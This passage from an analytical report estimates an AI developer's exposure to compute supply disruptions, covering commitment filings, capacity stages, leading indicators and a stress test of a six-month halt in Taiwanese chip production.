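The October filing had already described agreements made after June, so the change of date explains less than one might expect. Anthropic's commitments grew mostly before October. Its minimum purchases and unstarted leases rose from $104.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $587.0 billion six months later, before allowing for overlap. Journalists had reported many of the deals by then. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* put the total far closer to Forlini's figure than to the amendment's.

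The next revision is easier to interpret because the cut-off date and the type of commitment stayed the same. Between 2 and 10 November, the total rose 0.6%, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. The part due in the year after September rose from $69.8 billion to $70.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors and EconoTimes.

Anthropic published four versions of its registration statement in just over three weeks. The first carried the standard warning that its information "is not complete and may be changed". Analysts should therefore note which version each amount comes from and compare amounts only when their definitions match.

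### Announced, contracted, delivered and powered capacity

None of these revisions changed how many chips Anthropic was running that week. Capacity goes through several stages before a developer can use it, and each stage has its own evidence. A company announces a plan, signs a contract, receives the hardware and runs it on a working power supply.

Using the wrong stage can change exposure severalfold. Take an invented developer that loses a working site of 0.3 gigawatts.

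| Stage | Typical evidence | Developer's total | Site's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press releases | 5.0 GW | 6% |
| Contracted | Filings | 3.0 GW | 10% |
| Delivered | Suppliers' accounts, reports of installed racks | 1.2 GW | 25% |
| Powered | Power records, operators' statements | 1.0 GW | 30% |

Only the 30% figure measures what the developer would lose in a disruption tonight. The contracted total, minus what has already arrived, helps measure exposure to late deliveries.

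Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. A contract signed in December 2026 would therefore provide little before the end of 2027. Anthropic also warned in its November amendment that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners can't raise money, as Cape Fear Advisors reported.

Commitments due in the first year look much firmer than the overall total, so an analyst can rely on them far more. About 24% of the $895.4 billion total is conditional or open to termination, compared with only $4.3 billion, or 6%, of the $69.8 billion due in the first year.

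Payments can also help show what has arrived. Sean points out that payments under the three cloud contracts are made only as the cloud providers deliver capacity. However, delivery doesn't prove that the chips are running.

### Indicators that arrive sooner than accounts

Analysts can use several public sources to update an old figure within days or weeks. These sources measure the whole industry or a single building, so the analyst still has to work out which developer the data applies to.

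| Indicator | Usual delay | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue of TSMC and Taiwanese server makers | Up to 10 days after the month ends | A sudden fall in chip or server sales | Includes other products and changes in price |
| South Korean exports | About a day after the 10th and 20th of each month | A sudden fall in chip exports | Combines all customers and many types of chip |
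| Taiwanese exports | About 10 days after the month ends | Shipments of servers and chips by destination country | Rarely reveals the final user |
| Satellite images | Days to months, depending on the site | Construction and cooling equipment | Can't show which chips are inside |

TSMC's monthly figure is available because Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their sales each month. To estimate how much of a change comes from volume, the analyst has to remove the change in price:

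volume growth = (1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + price growth) − 1

If revenue rises by 30% and average prices by 10%, volume has grown by about 18%. TSMC reports in Taiwan dollars but earns most of its revenue in US dollars, so a change in the exchange rate can look like a change in output. Its monthly revenue figure also doesn't separate accelerators from phone chips, so a fall in accelerator production could stay hidden if phone makers took up the freed wafer capacity.

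Chips take months to reach a data centre, so a sharp fall in TSMC's sales would signal a shortage before developers felt it. Server makers' sales would fall later, which would help the analyst track the shortage along the supply chain.

South Korea's figures need the same correction for prices, and the early ones also depend on how many working days fell in the period.

Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements, partly by counting cooling units. Satellite images can reveal a new building before any filing mentions it, but the racks inside may still be empty, and the company that will use the site may be unknown.

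### Publishing both ends of the range

After all this, some links will still be missing. The simplest honest treatment is to calculate exposure twice. The first calculation assumes that none of the unknown links lead to the supplier that fails. The second assumes that all of them do:

lower figure = known share

upper figure = known share + unknown share

For a general estimate of concentration, the analyst should assign all the unknown links to the largest known supplier in the second calculation.

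Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of compute. An analyst has traced 450 megawatts to chips from foundry T and 250 to chips from other foundries, but can't trace the remaining 300. If T's chips all disappeared, the developer would lose between 45% and 75% of its compute, depending on how much of the untraced part uses them. Leaving the untraced 300 megawatts out of the total would give 450 ÷ 700, or 64%. That figure assumes that T's share is the same in the untraced part as in the traced part, which is doubtful if some suppliers are more secretive than others.

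Out-of-date figures widen the range. Suppose satellite images show that the developer has since opened a 200-megawatt site, and nobody outside the company knows whose chips it uses. The total is now 1,200 megawatts, of which 500 are untraced. The lower figure falls to 450 ÷ 1,200, or 38%, and the upper figure rises to 950 ÷ 1,200, or 79%. The gap always equals the unknown share, so the analyst can see which missing fact matters most. Learning whose chips are in the new site would narrow the gap from 42 percentage points to 25.

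Gaps also accumulate from one level of the supply chain to the next. If an analyst knows the cloud for 90% of a developer's compute, the chip for 95% of that part, and the memory maker for half of the compute whose chip is known, only 43% of the total is traceable to a memory maker. The range for any memory maker's possible share is then 57 percentage points wide.

A supplier's accounts can sometimes lower the upper figure even when the customer is unnamed. SpaceX's largest customer, very probably Anthropic, paid it $5.028 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if that customer was another company, Anthropic can't have paid SpaceX more than that, so SpaceX's share of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill was at most about 51%.

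The lower figure is reliable only if the known links are real, so links that a language model has extracted should count as unknown until someone has checked the source. The ends of the range aren't equally likely, and the middle isn't automatically the best guess. An analyst who has a best guess should publish it separately and explain the evidence for it.

As with the ranges for rationing, the upper figures can't be added together, because the 300 untraced megawatts in the original example can't all depend on T and also all depend on a competitor.

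Even the upper figure can be too low if every supplier depends on the same undisclosed supplier. For example, the chips behind the 250 megawatts traced to other foundries may need the same quartz as T's chips. If the analyst doesn't know the alternatives to such an input or how much of it is in stock, the range for a long stoppage may run from 0% to 100%. That range should appear on a separate line in the results, because including it in every supplier's range would make them all too wide to be useful.

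## A worked stress test of a six-month halt in Taiwanese chip production

Suppose every chip factory and packaging line in Taiwan stops on the same day and stays shut for six months, with no damage to buildings or machines. Chips that have already left the island still reach their data centres, and data centres elsewhere keep running. A blockade or a long power grid failure could cause such a halt, but the calculation depends only on how long it lasts.

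The scenario deliberately covers only the halt in chip production. A war would probably also bring sanctions, cyberattacks and a financial crisis, any of which could leave a developer with less compute or money.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic names a disruption to Taiwanese chip production as a risk in its registration statement. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports the filing's warning that events such as military conflict, a blockade, tariffs and economic coercion could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026), the filing also states that Anthropic relies on a handful of companies, mostly East Asian, for its processors and memory. *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險* (翁, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, adds two more risks, natural disasters in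 Taiwan and a short supply of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and the United States.

The chip and memory risks can't simply be added together, because a memory shortage does no further harm if no processors arrive. They are also linked, because a halt in Taiwan would cut memory output too. Micron produces much of its memory there, and SK Hynix has TSMC make the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks, HBM4. Samsung could stockpile finished HBM4 for the restart because it makes that layer in its own foundry, but SK Hynix couldn't simply do the same.

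### Published estimates of the cost

Widely cited estimates of the global economic cost of a Taiwan crisis, published from 2022 to 2024, differ by a factor of about five. The research firm Rhodium Group (2022) estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or military response. That includes up to $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue that companies using Taiwan's chips could lose. The Institute for Economics and Peace (2023) put the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. Bloomberg Economics (January 2024) estimated the cost at 5% of world output for a blockade, and about 10%, or $10 trillion, for a war that draws in the United States. Its estimates include the effects of missing chips, disrupted trade with China and turmoil in financial markets.

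The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rhodium's figure is activity at risk, some of which firms could shift or postpone, while the other two are falls in output. The estimates also depend on the assumption about how far manufacturers can work without Taiwanese chips, which also explains the difference between the 23% and 40% losses in the supplier-network example.

None of these estimates shows how much compute a developer would lose, and they describe an industry in which AI was far smaller. Epoch AI's estimated growth rate implies that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rose about tenfold between the time of the Bloomberg estimate and mid-2026.

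### The base case

A developer that receives no chips keeps what it has while its plan moves on. If its compute would have grown by a factor of *g* in a year, and deliveries stop for *m* months, then

gap = 1 − 1 ÷ *g*^(*m*/12)

The base case sets *g* to 2.5, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth factor for the computing power of chips sold each quarter. Six months of growth at that rate would multiply installed compute by √2.5, or 1.58. Without deliveries, the developer would have only 1 ÷ 1.58, or 63%, of the compute it planned for, a gap of 37%, even though all its existing machines would still be running.

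The 2.5 figure is the growth rate for new chips, but the formula requires the growth rate of the whole stock. The two rates are equal if sales have grown at a steady rate for long enough and few chips are retired. They are close in practice, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold annual growth in total compute capacity, which would make the gap 38%.

The same page gives 4.6-fold growth for the capacity to run AI agents, which produces a gap of 53%. This growth rate is higher because running agents depends on memory and communication between chips, where newer hardware has improved faster than in raw arithmetic. The 53% is therefore a loss of useful agent work, and the number of missing chips is unchanged.

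If all of TSMC halted production, a developer's compute would fall below plan after 13–26 weeks, according to the earlier estimates, because chips already in transit would still arrive. The base case below assumes a delay of four months and a starting level of 100 units.

| Months after the halt begins | Planned compute | Actual compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 136 | 136 | 0% |
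| 10 | 215 | 136 | 37% |
| 12 | 250 | 171 | 32% |
| 18 | 395 | 316 | 20% |

The gap is widest four months after the factories reopen. From then on, the shortfall stays at 79 units and shrinks as a percentage of planned compute only because the plan keeps growing. Over all 18 months, the developer loses 22% of its planned compute, which is its exposure.

#### Why no published rate fits a single developer

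Both of Epoch AI's rates are worldwide figures, and the largest developers have grown faster. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, six months without deliveries would leave it with 50% less compute than it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold, but spending is a poor proxy for compute. Falling chip prices per unit of computing power make compute grow faster than spending, while expensive short-term rentals like Anthropic's make it grow more slowly.

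Deliveries are also uneven. The total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful model. That quarter's shipments exceed all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates at 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.7 million. A developer waiting for a new generation of chips could have planned to triple its compute in the six months it loses, which would make its gap 67%.

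An analyst who knows a developer's delivery schedule can drop the growth rate altogether:

gap = deliveries missed ÷ (compute running + deliveries missed)

No developer publishes such a schedule. But the growth-rate version doesn't depend on how much compute the developer starts with, so the wide range for Anthropic's starting point doesn't affect the result.

### Which assumption moves the result most

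The base case assumes no accelerators come from outside Taiwan, nobody holds spare stock, and the factories make up all lost production as soon as they reopen. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the three rationing cases. Rationing requires some output to divide, so in those cases a fifth of normal output continues outside Taiwan. The developer's own orders are smaller than that fifth.

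| Change to the base case | Widest gap | Exposure over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 22% |
| A fifth of output survives, and suppliers serve this developer first | 0% | 0% |
| A fifth survives, and every buyer gets the same fraction of its order | 29% | 18% |
| A fifth survives, and this developer comes last | 37% | 22% |
| Output recovers in a straight line over a year | 50% | 35% |
| Factories restart at their old output and resume growing from there | 37% | 28% |
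| The developer had planned fourfold growth | 50% | 28% |
| Suppliers hold one month of spare stock | 32% | 18% |
| Chips in transit last three months instead of four | 37% | 22% |
| Chips in transit last six months instead of four | 37% | 21% |

The rationing rule has the widest effect on a developer's loss, which can range from zero to the full loss. The rule matters only if some production survives, and it doesn't change the outcome for the industry. An analyst studying one developer should therefore focus mainly on its priority for the remaining chips, while one studying the whole industry can ignore priority and look at recovery.

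The recovery assumption is the weakest part of the base case, because TSMC would probably not expand its factories during a blockade. If expansion also pauses for six months, the developer stays six months behind its old plan indefinitely, and the gap remains at 37% instead of shrinking. A slow restart widens the gap even after the first new chips arrive, because deliveries are too small to keep up with the plan. For a developer that had planned fourfold growth, a year-long recovery raises the widest gap to 62%, more than the faster growth or the slower recovery produces alone.

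The amount of stock in transit hardly changes exposure over 18 months, because a longer pipeline gives the developer more time to prepare but also means that the missing deliveries are later, larger ones. It matters a good deal over a shorter period. With six months in transit instead of three, exposure over the first year falls from 21% to 13%.

#### Competing for the chips already running

Developers short of new chips would try to rent existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, which leaves a large pool to bid for. OpenAI alone used 10–15%. If it started at 12% and kept to a plan of 2.5-fold annual growth, it would need 19% of the world's stock by the end of the six-month halt, assuming that stock stayed fixed. If it rented the additional 7 percentage points from other users, its exposure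 would be zero, but those users would lose that compute.

Renting more compute would be expensive. The hourly price of renting a GPU had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, while every factory was working. Renting also can't work for everyone, since five developers that together use half of the world's compute would need nearly 80% of it to stay on the same plan.

Anthropic could lose out in this competition. From early 2027, SpaceX can use the 90-day notice clause in its contract with Anthropic, and a halt in Taiwan would make SpaceX's machines much more valuable to xAI. If SpaceX provides 35–52% of Anthropic's compute and takes all of it back during the halt, the widest gap grows from 37% to between 59% and 70%. This increase would come from the contract, not from lost chip production, and is larger than most of the changes in the table. SpaceX would lose its largest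 customer but might quickly find another.

### Whether users or research go short

A developer can choose which work the missing compute affects. If it serves every user it had planned to serve, research takes the whole loss:

research compute lost = gap ÷ research's share of planned compute

Anthropic has more room to cut research than its total compute suggests. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If research takes 70% of planned compute and absorbs all of a 37% gap, it loses 53% of its compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. With that split, research would lose 74%.

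These losses are measured against the plan. Anthropic's research compute would also shrink by a quarter from its starting level, because the company would move machines from research to meet growing demand from users. The calculation assumes that any chip can be used for either research or serving users.

### From lost compute to slower progress

Losing 37% of compute does not make models 37% worse, or even delay them by 37%. Developers also learn to get more from each chip. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, so that after a year a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to reach the same performance. If progress depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, the delay is

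months of progress lost = months without chips × [1 − *s* × ln *e* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *e*)]

Here *e* is the yearly gain in efficiency, and *s* is the speed at which efficiency improves during the halt, compared with normal.

| Efficiency improves at | Progress lost in six months without chips |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 2.0 months |
| Half speed | 4.0 months |
| Not at all | 6.0 months |

If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the figure in the first row rises to 2.7 months. The result depends more on *s*, which nobody has measured for a halt like this.

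Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to expect a short delay. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A million H100 equivalents running at 40% of peak speed would complete that many operations in about three days, so a developer of Anthropic's size could keep training models like these throughout the halt.

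But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that prioritized serving users would cut those experiments. If research compute shrinks by a quarter, efficiency gains are therefore likely to slow, but they are unlikely to stop, since researchers would still have the other three-quarters and a strong reason to use it well. Two to four months of lost progress seems a fair estimate for the base case, though it rests on a simple formula and a guess about *s*.

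Anthropic told investors that even a brief lack of compute could make it fall behind competitors quickly, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书自曝五大风险* (2026). A halt in Taiwan would also slow its main competitors, so Anthropic would fall behind only if it lost more compute than they did or used what remained less well.

### From lost compute to lost revenue

Lost revenue is harder to estimate, and dividing published revenue by published compute spending gives only a rough figure. *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO* (Yu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so each dollar of compute brought in an average of $1.72. At that average, losing 37% of the quarter's compute would have reduced revenue by about $6.2 billion.

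The average depends heavily on which spending it includes. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent less than a third of $8.9 billion on compute to serve customers. It therefore earned about $5.50 or more for each dollar of that spending. Applying that figure to all missing compute would triple the estimated loss, even though most of the missing machines would have been used for research and brought in no revenue that quarter.

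Neither average gives the revenue lost with the last unit of compute. Suppose a developer serves customers with ten equal blocks of compute. The most valuable earns $19, the next $17, and so on down to $1, for a total of $100. If the developer loses three blocks and can choose which uses to drop, it drops the three least valuable and loses $5 + $3 + $1 = $9. Using the average of $10 a block would put the loss at $30.

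Higher prices could also reduce the loss. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If supply stayed fixed while demand kept rising, a developer could charge more for the capacity it has. Anthropic's costs would also be lower than planned, because it pays its three main clouds only as they deliver capacity.

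Customers who can't get reliable service may leave for good, which would cost the developer more than a few months' revenue. Some of the missing compute might also have run a new, more profitable model. In the base case, defensible estimates of the loss range from nothing, if the developer takes all the missing compute from research, to 37% of planned revenue, if it cuts research and service by the same proportion and every customer is equally valuable. Permanent departures could raise the loss further. Any single figure within that range mostly reflects an assumption about how the developer would behave.

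### Factories outside Taiwan and other defences

TSMC's factories in Arizona are the defence that people mention most often. Production outside Taiwan reduces the gap in proportion:

remaining gap = gap × (1 − share made outside Taiwan)

TSMC has said Arizona will eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips. If 30% of a developer's chips came from Arizona, the base-case gap would fall from 37% to 26%. To keep the gap below 20%, nearly half of the chips would have to come from outside Taiwan.

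Arizona is weakest in finished accelerators, which are the output that counts. The first Blackwell wafer made there, which Nvidia and TSMC presented in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor began building a packaging plant in Arizona that month, with production planned for early 2028. Until American plants can package accelerators in large numbers, Arizona's wafers would pile up during a halt in Taiwan unless packaging companies in other countries had spare capacity, which is scarce even in normal times. Priority orders from the US government could also leave developers with less of Arizona's output than the factory's share suggests.

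Other foundries could do little within six months because adapting a chip to a new process takes too long, unless the chip was designed for two foundries from the start. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2025 that both TSMC and Samsung would make the company's AI5 chip. A frontier developer or its chip designer could also design for two foundries, but would pay for two designs every generation.

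China's foundries would keep making chips for Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting both imported and Chinese-made chips. American developers could hardly use the Chinese-made chips, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks breaking its export rules.

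Keeping old chips longer would help little, because compute has grown so fast that old chips provide only a small share of it. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and developers retire chips at the age of four, the chips due to retire over the next six months provide only 1.5% of current compute. Postponing their retirement narrows the gap by about one percentage point.

Breakdowns could easily cancel that gain, since replacement parts come from the same factories. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. If every fault destroyed a chip, that rate would eliminate 4.5% of the chips in six months and widen the gap from 37% to 40%. Most faults don't destroy the chip, so the true effect should be smaller.

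Spare stock works better than any of these within six months. Three months of stored deliveries would reduce the widest gap from 37% to 20%. But for that reserve, a developer growing 2.5-fold a year would have to hold idle chips equal to a quarter of everything it runs, and replace them as newer chips appear. In the 2026 market, it would also have had to divert those chips from work already waiting for them.
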